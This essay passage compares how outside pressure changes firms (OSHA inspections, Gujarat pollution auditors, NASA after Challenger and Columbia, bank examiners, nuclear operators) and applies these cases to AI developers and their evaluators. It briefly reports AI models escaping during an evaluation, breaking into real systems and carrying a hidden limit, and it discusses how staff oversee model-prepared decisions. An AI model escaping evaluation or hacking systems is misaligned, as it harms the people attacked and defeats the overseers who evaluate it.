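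Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own logs, because an inspector who finds poor records makes a firm keep better ones, which can look like a rise in injuries.

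Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are quite uncertain, and the true reductions could be as small as 2% for injuries and 8% for their cost. The decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no loss of jobs or sales, but their data could not rule out a fall or rise in sales of about 8%.

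Levine told Congress that the team had analysed the inspections like a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor reviewed the article and rated its evidence for cause and effect only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the state had drawn its random sample, so they chose comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. The groups could therefore differ in some hidden way, though this is less likely because their injury trends were similar before the inspections. The inspections probably prevented injuries, but inspectors can also impose fines, so the result doesn't show what criticism achieves without legal power behind it.

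### One press release and its neighbours

The Californian study could not measure whether an inspection also frightened firms that the inspector never visited. Johnson (2020) studied a similar question in *Regulation by Shaming*. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cut-off of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce the rule, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below the cut-off.

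Johnson studied other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of the fined firm. A press release reduced the violations that inspectors later found there by 73%. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* sets out the calculation. OSHA's offices did not follow the press-release rule strictly, so a fine just above the line raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. Neighbours of firms just above the line had 0.45 fewer violations on average than neighbours of firms just below it. If the additional press releases caused that whole difference, each one prevented 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 violations per inspection. This is 73% of the average of 2.36 violations among neighbours of firms below the line.

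Several checks support the result. When Johnson repeated the analysis with invented cut-offs, the effect disappeared. Nearby firms in other sectors, whose managers had less reason to read about the case, did not improve. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection fell by almost half among the neighbours, though such accidents are rare and this estimate is less certain.

The study's best-known figure is that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Johnson explained the calculation to the trade magazine Safety+Health in *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). In the three years after a press release, OSHA made about 311 inspections in the same industry within 31 miles and found about 30% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 48%. The press release was therefore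 equivalent to 311 × 30 ÷ 48 inspections, which comes to 194 with these rounded figures, close to the published 210.

The 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more inspections per press release, because it counted only the 20 or so inspections within five kilometres. This figure is less reliable than the finding that violations fell. It depends heavily on the size of the area counted, and it includes a press release's effect on neighbouring firms but leaves out any such effect of an inspection. OSHA also could not replace inspections with press releases, since each release reports what an inspector found.

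Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the 2009 policy, told the magazine that too many things affect safety to credit a press release. The cut-off addresses much of this objection, because those other things should be about the same just above and just below it. He also doubted that the effect would last, but in the draft it was still present after three years. His complaint that a firm with a hundred small violations might never receive a fine large enough for a press release is harder to answer. The first Trump administration ended the policy.

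Johnson thinks employers feared their own workers. A press release led to large improvements where unions were strong and none where they were weak. Workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby can demand changes at their own if they have some bargaining power. This explanation is less secure than the main result, because union strength was not randomly assigned, and areas with strong unions differ in other ways too. Johnson also tested whether employers had just learned what inspectors were looking for. If so, they should mainly have corrected the violations described in the press release, but other violations fell at least as much. Customers could matter as well. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

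### Choosing, paying and checking auditors in Gujarat

A press release about an inspection helps only if the inspector told the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories have had to submit yearly reports from private auditors since 1996, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system.

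| | Existing system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the work | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, who repeated 20% of the readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

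Under the existing system, the usual fee did not cover the cost of measuring pollution properly, so some auditors probably invented their readings. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The reform made such false reports 80% less likely. Some auditing companies worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

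The reform also reduced the plants' pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

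The regulator's use of penalties explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of its actions on readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of its actions on readings above ten times the limit. The plants furthest over the limit therefore had the most to lose from an honest report and cut their pollution, while moderate offenders mostly carried on as before.

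Duflo and colleagues tested the parts of the reform together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The researchers also doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, a higher fee without checks might only have enriched dishonest auditors. The trial lasted two years, and the engineers who checked the auditors might have started colluding with them later.

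The research also changed how the regulator worked. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 and cited the findings in its revised scheme of January 2015. 3ie supported the study, so it has a reason to emphasise this success, but the change is on public record. It is comparable to an AI developer adopting a new programme because of evidence that outsiders produced. However, the regulator was unusually receptive because it had helped design the trial and already thought the audits were useless.

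The audit rules that India's national government issued in August 2025 went less far. They forbid auditors to have financial or other ties to the industries they audit, but leave how auditors are paid to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

### Conduct without the reasons for it

In all three studies, the researchers measured what firms did, but they did not observe how anyone at a firm decided to do it. Suppose a dye works in Surat halves the pollution in its waste water. The manager may have made a single decision to switch on idle treatment equipment. Or the firm may have changed its decision premises, by requiring staff to test each tank before emptying it or by giving an engineer the authority to stop production. Any of these changes could produce the same reading at the outlet pipe.

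How long an improvement lasts is weak evidence of whether a company has changed how it makes decisions. The five-year decline in injuries in California suggests more than a brief reaction to the inspector's visit. But a guardrail prevents falls for decades, even if the company chooses its next machine the same way it chose the last.

The studies also measure averages. Violations could fall by 73% because every neighbour corrected about three-quarters of its hazards, or because three-quarters of the neighbours corrected all of theirs and the rest ignored the news. An outsider can therefore predict a message's average effect without being able to predict what any one firm will do. The results are hard to reconcile with Luhmann's stronger claim, because OSHA wanted other employers to become safer and many did. They are compatible with the weaker claim that each firm interprets the news by its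 own criteria, and Johnson's finding about unions gives that claim some support.

### Boycotts and cage-free eggs

Campaigners have no fines to publicise and cannot assign auditors. The sociologist Brayden King studied nationally reported boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media coverage, and when their reputation or sales were already declining. This fits Cyert and March's account of when complaints matter. But activists choose their targets and may prefer companies that look ready to give in. King's sample also leaves out boycotts that national newspapers did not report, most of which probably failed.

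Animal-welfare groups have an unusually long record of campaigning for companies to change their policies. In the ten years to about 2023, they won some 3,000 new corporate policies, according to Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds many of the groups. Their best-known campaigns asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Almost 1,000 companies had done so, 88% of those whose deadline had passed.

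That is a high rate for voluntary promises, and it is evidence against decoupling, since most of these companies changed what they bought as well as what they said. But the campaigns may not have caused all of the change, because several American states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens and some companies would have had to switch anyway. The figure also gives every company equal weight, however many hens are affected, so a small café chain that kept its promise counts as much as a supermarket that broke one.

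### The case for campaigns against AI developers

Some people who want safer AI think their movement should copy these methods. It includes policy researchers, who advise companies politely, and protesters, who demand a halt to development. It has had few organisations that take a middle approach, in which permanent staff choose one company, make a specific request and increase the pressure if the company refuses. Animal-welfare groups divide this work. Some negotiate with food companies as friendly experts, while others organise petitions and protests against companies that will not negotiate.

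Supporters of this idea also cite other movements. Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and pressure probably hastened Starbucks' adoption of Fair Trade coffee. These case studies have no comparison groups, so they are weaker evidence than the work of Johnson or Duflo. Research on the anti-abortion movement suggests that boycotting everything one company sells may work better than boycotting one product from every company. If so, Microsoft might be easier to influence than OpenAI, because it sells many other products that customers could boycott.

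A former campaigner at The Humane League, one of the more confrontational animal-welfare groups, supports the idea but doubts how well it will work. In their experience, a company gives in when it expects resisting the campaign to cost at least as much as conceding. Suppose a hotel chain spends $10 million a year on eggs, and cage-free eggs cost 15% more. Conceding costs $1.5 million a year, so a campaign that threatens $2 million in lost bookings and wasted staff time should succeed. An AI developer that falls behind its competitors might lose far more than that, and cannot predict how much.

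The campaigner also worried about what to ask for. Food companies readily promise to care about animals but resist committing to a named standard, because outsiders can tell when they break it. AI often had no agreed standard to name. Animal-welfare groups had faced the same problem when they wanted farms to raise slower-growing chickens before anyone knew which breeds were best. They asked companies to promise to use, by 2024, whichever breeds an independent certifier approved once the research was finished. Similarly, before anyone has written the safety tests, an AI developer could promise to run whichever ones an independent body approves and to publish the results.

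## Where comparisons with other organisations fail

A promise to use whichever chicken breeds an independent body approves can work because the body can count and weigh the birds. A method borrowed from another industry needs similar conditions to work at an AI developer. People who write about AI developers also borrow from NASA, banking and nuclear power, and these comparisons fail at different points.

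### NASA after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket through a joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. Managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

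As well as a new joint, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) asked NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources and to create a safety office with "direct authority" throughout the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible, brought astronauts into launch decisions and re-examined its list of critical parts. It also created the safety office, which NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* described as the "final arbiter of safety and related matters".

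In 2003 a piece of foam from the fuel tank hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing seven more people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who worked on the board's staff, explains in *System Effects* that the new safety office never got the direct authority the Commission had wanted. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and were funded by the activities they oversaw. Other reforms were real but gradually weakened. Congress and the White House cut the budget while expecting NASA to help build a space station, so the agency cut safety staff and relied more on contractors. Between the two disasters, the shuttle flew 87 missions without a major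 accident, which made those cuts look harmless.

Vaughan calls the gradual acceptance of O-ring erosion and foam strikes the normalisation of deviance. When gas first eroded an O-ring, which violated the design, engineers studied the damage and decided that the joint could tolerate it, and the shuttle came back safely. The next time, they had a precedent, so they took the erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. When the damage got worse, they widened the range they considered normal. By the eve of each disaster, worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe. During Columbia's last flight, managers asked engineers to show a "mandatory need" for photographs of the wing, although only the photographs could have shown whether there was one.

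People throughout NASA knew about the O-rings, but senior managers depended on the project engineers to tell them how serious the problem was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it didn't require anyone to hide anything.

NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the Columbia board's chapter comparing the Columbia and Challenger accidents, so the board's conclusion does not independently support her theory. She also acknowledges hindsight bias, since nobody can list the accidents that the 1986 reforms prevented.

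The NASA lesson applies to organisations that keep operating with usually harmless faults, have overseers who depend on the people they oversee, and face schedule pressure that outlasts any reform. OpenAI seems to have been similar in June 2026, when its staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. But the Columbia board could read years of NASA's internal risk assessments, while the public has no comparable records from OpenAI to show whether earlier escapes had made staff less alarmed by new ones.

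NASA also flew one design for decades, while developers replace their models several times a year, so their staff have less time to get used to a particular fault or to understand it. And NASA's schedule pressure came largely from the government, which could have relieved it with more money or fewer missions. No single outsider can relieve the pressure on a developer when it comes from investors and competitors.

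NASA's response to the second disaster is one of the clearest examples of translation outside AI. When NASA heard that the board would recommend a new safety centre, it began designing one before it had the details, and later found that its design differed from what the board recommended. The board also blamed NASA's culture, so NASA asked for bids on a cultural analysis, with a three-week deadline that it later extended by ten days. The winning contractor surveyed staff, 40% of whom replied, and restated the board's findings as problems of communication and decision-making. It then trained managers to listen and encouraged engineers to speak up. When Vaughan was writing, this work was still under way and had left schedule pressure and the distribution of power untouched.

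Vaughan also found, when she read the records of the Rogers Commission, that its members had misread how NASA managers made decisions because they did not understand the language the managers used. This is a good reason for evaluators to spend months inside an AI developer.

### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's six evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Bank examiners work to close a similar gap, but they also have powers that METR lacks.

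In the United States, federal examiners have a legal right to inspect a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove executives. METR works inside Anthropic by agreement and cannot give it orders, so it relies on the public's reaction to what it publishes. Examiners have less freedom to publish, because the law keeps most of their findings confidential.

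Confidentiality also makes it easier to give bank examiners wide access, because an examiner who leaks a bank's information commits a crime. AI developers have to rely on contracts and the evaluator's security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Global Security Mag quotes Jacob Krell, the security consultant who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, as saying that the bank comparison "works against them". Large banks get teams of examiners whose members rotate and who use methods established over decades. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it admits more evaluators as its models become more capable. METR could probably afford more people, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it can't buy an established method.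 An examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but there is no agreed standard for how much evidence a developer needs before it trains a more dangerous model.

Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. American banks also pay for much of their supervision, through fees to their regulators, but a bank cannot pick its examiners or stop paying after a bad report. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. According to Reuters, Anthropic also decides which of three levels of access each evaluator gets, and only evaluators at the upper two can publish without its approval.

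The comparison would hold only if evaluators had a right to enter without the company's consent, an agreed standard, and someone with the power to enforce it. Even these conditions would not guarantee success. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve admitted that its supervisors had noticed the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

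In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect its members' plants and tells chief executives how their plants compare. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, presents the institute as a surprising success for self-regulation. The companies were hostages of each other because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The best operators therefore had a reason to put pressure on the worst.

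The watchdog group POGO spent two years investigating the government's nuclear regulator and, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), accused it of letting serious safety problems go unfixed for years. The accusation concerns the regulator, so the institute could still have improved the plants, but it is a reason not to assume that every known problem was fixed. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements against new plants, whose members learned enough engineering and law to diagnose each plant's faults. Peer pressure, protest and new regulation were all present after 1979, and there was no group of similar companies without them, so we cannot say how much each contributed.

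Mutual policing works if companies lose when a competitor has an accident and gain little from keeping their methods secret. Most American electricity companies sold power in separate territories, so they could share what they knew about running a reactor without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and sharing a safety lesson may reveal how a company trains its models.

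AI developers also do not yet seem to suffer from each other's failures. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Three days later, Anthropic completed a record stock-market listing, although its models had also broken into real systems. A fatal accident could change this, but any mutual policing that followed would come too late to prevent that accident.

Developers that agree to restrain themselves may also break competition law, which is less of a concern for inspectors who share advice on maintaining valves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants developers to set common safety standards and limit the pace of progress together, but concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

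### Firms whose harm could be counted

The experiments on workplace safety and pollution are better evidence of cause and effect than any of these histories, but they depended on measurable harm, such as injuries or polluted waste water. The remedy was usually known too.

The AI dangers that people argue about most have not happened, so evaluators have to judge arguments about them. For its April review of Anthropic's case that its models could not automate research, METR used a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR still could not measure the risk. The experiments are a better guide to harms that have already occurred, such as sexualised images or wrong medical doses, because outsiders can count them.

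The experiments also covered hundreds of firms, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers. If a public warning persuades three out of four firms to become safer, a regulator with 400 factories can expect about 300 of them to improve. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies dominate the frontier of AI. There, the same warning might fail at the developer that matters most.

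Johnson attributes the effect of press releases to employers' fear of their own workers. That explanation may apply more strongly to AI developers. AI researchers rarely have unions, but their skills are scarce and they can leave for a competitor, so they may have more bargaining power than most factory workers.

### What makes developers harder or easier to influence

A developer is harder to influence when hazards are disputed, because it can accept a critic's standard and still deny that its model violates that standard. Models also change quickly, so criticism often comes late. METR, for example, finished reviewing Opus 4.6 when Anthropic already had a stronger model. But rapid change also gives outsiders more chances to see whether a new rule works. A developer's rule about releases is first tested within months, while a rule about building reactors might not be tested for a decade.

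Competition makes it harder for a company to make any concession that slows it down, and some outsiders want more speed. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". But competition can also spread a concession. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when new recruits say they joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

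Amodei gives no figures, and he is defending his own strategy. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which fits Amodei's account. The narrower access OpenAI eventually gave them also fits, since recruits see what a company announces but have much more difficulty comparing the terms. Staff who leave also take their objections with them, so a developer that loses its most worried researchers might find its next decision easier to make.

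Concentrated control can help or hinder outside critics. NASA's administrator could not have relieved the agency's schedule pressure alone, but the head of an AI developer can often change a policy in an afternoon. A critic who persuades that person may get results quickly, though the same person can reverse them just as quickly. Critics who fail to persuade that person may have few alternatives. At xAI, for example, there are few people to try other than Elon Musk.

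Leaders of AI developers, unusually, agree with many of their critics. Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Owners of polluting factories rarely campaign for limits on their own output. Critics of AI developers can therefore skip much of the argument about whether the danger is real, and can quote the leaders' own statements to them.

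But a warning can have less effect when the company's leader already agrees with it. Amodei learns little from a warning he has already published himself, so by Luhmann's account it should barely irritate the company. A leader who shares the fear may also think this makes the company safer than its rivals, and therefore see it as a reason to keep going. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) concludes instead that people who take Amodei's warnings seriously should stop entrusting him with so much power. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about and preparing to sell shares.

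Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere leader still faces investors and competitors, and outsiders cannot check a leader's sincerity anyway. Developers are probably easier to influence than NASA or a dye works when a change is visible, inexpensive and popular with researchers. They are harder to influence on the pace of development, where they could lose their lead by making a concession and the danger is difficult to measure.

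### Whether a company can listen or learn

Most people who write about developers say that a company listened, believed something or learned a lesson. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a version of this idea in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that represents the world, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue them. They argue that a well-organised group can meet this definition without having any feelings.

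Their argument starts from a problem with voting. Suppose three directors agree to release a model only if its safeguards work and its tests are reliable.

| | Do the safeguards work? | Are the tests reliable? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group views if it must accept any set of consistent individual views and treat all members alike and all questions alike. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. If these directors vote only on the two conditions and then apply their rule, the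 company releases the model even though two of the three think it should not.

List and Pettit conclude that we cannot work out a group's judgement on a question just by asking its members about that question. Individualists reply that the directors chose the procedure and cast the votes, so their beliefs and choices still explain the result. List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members, and claim only that the group is often the better unit for explaining and predicting what happens. Their claim is convincing when a rule outlasts the people who made it, because an outsider who knows the rule can predict the next decision without knowing who the new directors are.

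A more serious problem is that many companies are too inconsistent to count as one agent on every subject. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic gave members of Congress one explanation of its hacking incidents and the public a different one a week later. It is more useful to ask which staff held which view, and whose view governed the next training run, because it makes little sense to ask what the company believed that week.

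Describing a group as if it had a mind also suggests feelings that it probably lacks. When a person apologises, remorse may stop them from doing the same thing again. A company's apology expresses what some of its staff think and perhaps commits the company to something, but it can affect the next decision only through the company's rules and people. Anthropic's apology over the hidden limit in Fable 5 is therefore much weaker evidence of change than the visible limit in Fable 5.1.

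An organisation can diverge far from its members, as NASA did. After the Columbia report, a woman at a NASA lunch burst into tears and told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again", according to Columbia Magazine. She plainly remembered Challenger, but remembering it could not give the safety office the authority it lacked. The Columbia board predicted that the energy the accident had produced would "inevitably dissipate over time", so it asked for changes to NASA's organisation.

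### When AI prepares the decisions

List and Pettit, like Cyert and March, had human members in mind, and Luhmann's examples were organisations where people write memos and attend meetings. AI now writes most of the code at leading developers and directs some of their research. A theory in which only people's communications produce decisions may therefore need revision.

*When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* (Roth, 2026) proposes treating a language model as a decision programme, Luhmann's term for an organisation's rules and goals. On this view, a model's output matters to an organisation when later decisions build on it. Roth gives the example of a credit-scoring system at one company that influences how other companies manage risk, because they anticipate its scores and adjust to them.

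The paper illustrates the idea with an exchange between ChatGPT and Gemini about a poem written as a tiny computer program. The program defines something called "love" and then crashes because nothing in it can handle love. Gemini interpreted the crash as feeling that exceeds the rules of software, while ChatGPT interpreted it as a failure to specify how love should work. People relayed each model's replies to the other, and the two positions became fixed as "humanist" and "formalist" roles.

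This is an illustration, as Roth acknowledges, and proves very little. The people involved chose what to relay, introduced the theory themselves and did not repeat the exchange to see whether it would turn out the same way. The models agreed with the theoretical interpretation when asked, but models often agree with whoever is asking. The useful part is the proposal itself, including its suggestion that organisations settle who may start, interpret, challenge or suspend a decision that a model has prepared.

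A model doesn't fit neatly into Luhmann's category. Staff can read an ordinary rule before they apply it, but nobody can read a model and know what it will do in a new case. The company learns about a model's judgement by watching it work, as it does with an employee. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and replace them all overnight. When a developer switches its internal work to a new model, it may change a premise behind thousands of small decisions without anyone having discussed them.

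Suppose the developer that the tenants' association wrote to gets 10,000 complaints a month. A model sorts them into twelve categories, and staff read a summary of the largest five. The model files the tenants' letter about eviction deadlines under "factual errors" and leaves out their request for a say in testing, so no person sees it. Here a model, rather than a person, has translated the letter. The same model could also help the tenants, because it can read all 10,000 letters, which no team would do. If it were instructed to pass on every request for a say in decisions, staff would see the tenants' request along with many others.

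Models may also change which objections employees hear from one another. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. Staff often asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. The study is from August 2025, when most engineers could fully delegate only a small part of their work, so the habit has probably spread since. If an engineer asks Claude whether an odd test result matters and gets a reassuring answer, no colleague learns of the result. This could make structural secrecy worse, although a developer that searched those conversations might find more warnings than NASA's managers heard.

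Luhmann's theory can account for some of the ways a model takes part in decisions. If an engineer studies a model's proposal and approves it, the approval is still a decision by the organisation, and the model has only prepared it. The theory is harder to apply if the engineer approves 200 proposals an hour without reading them, because the choice between alternatives then took place in the model and the approval is a formality. A developer could find out which is happening by planting serious errors in a sample of proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch few, an outsider who wants to influence the company's decisions should interview the company's staff and also ask to see the model's instructions and records.
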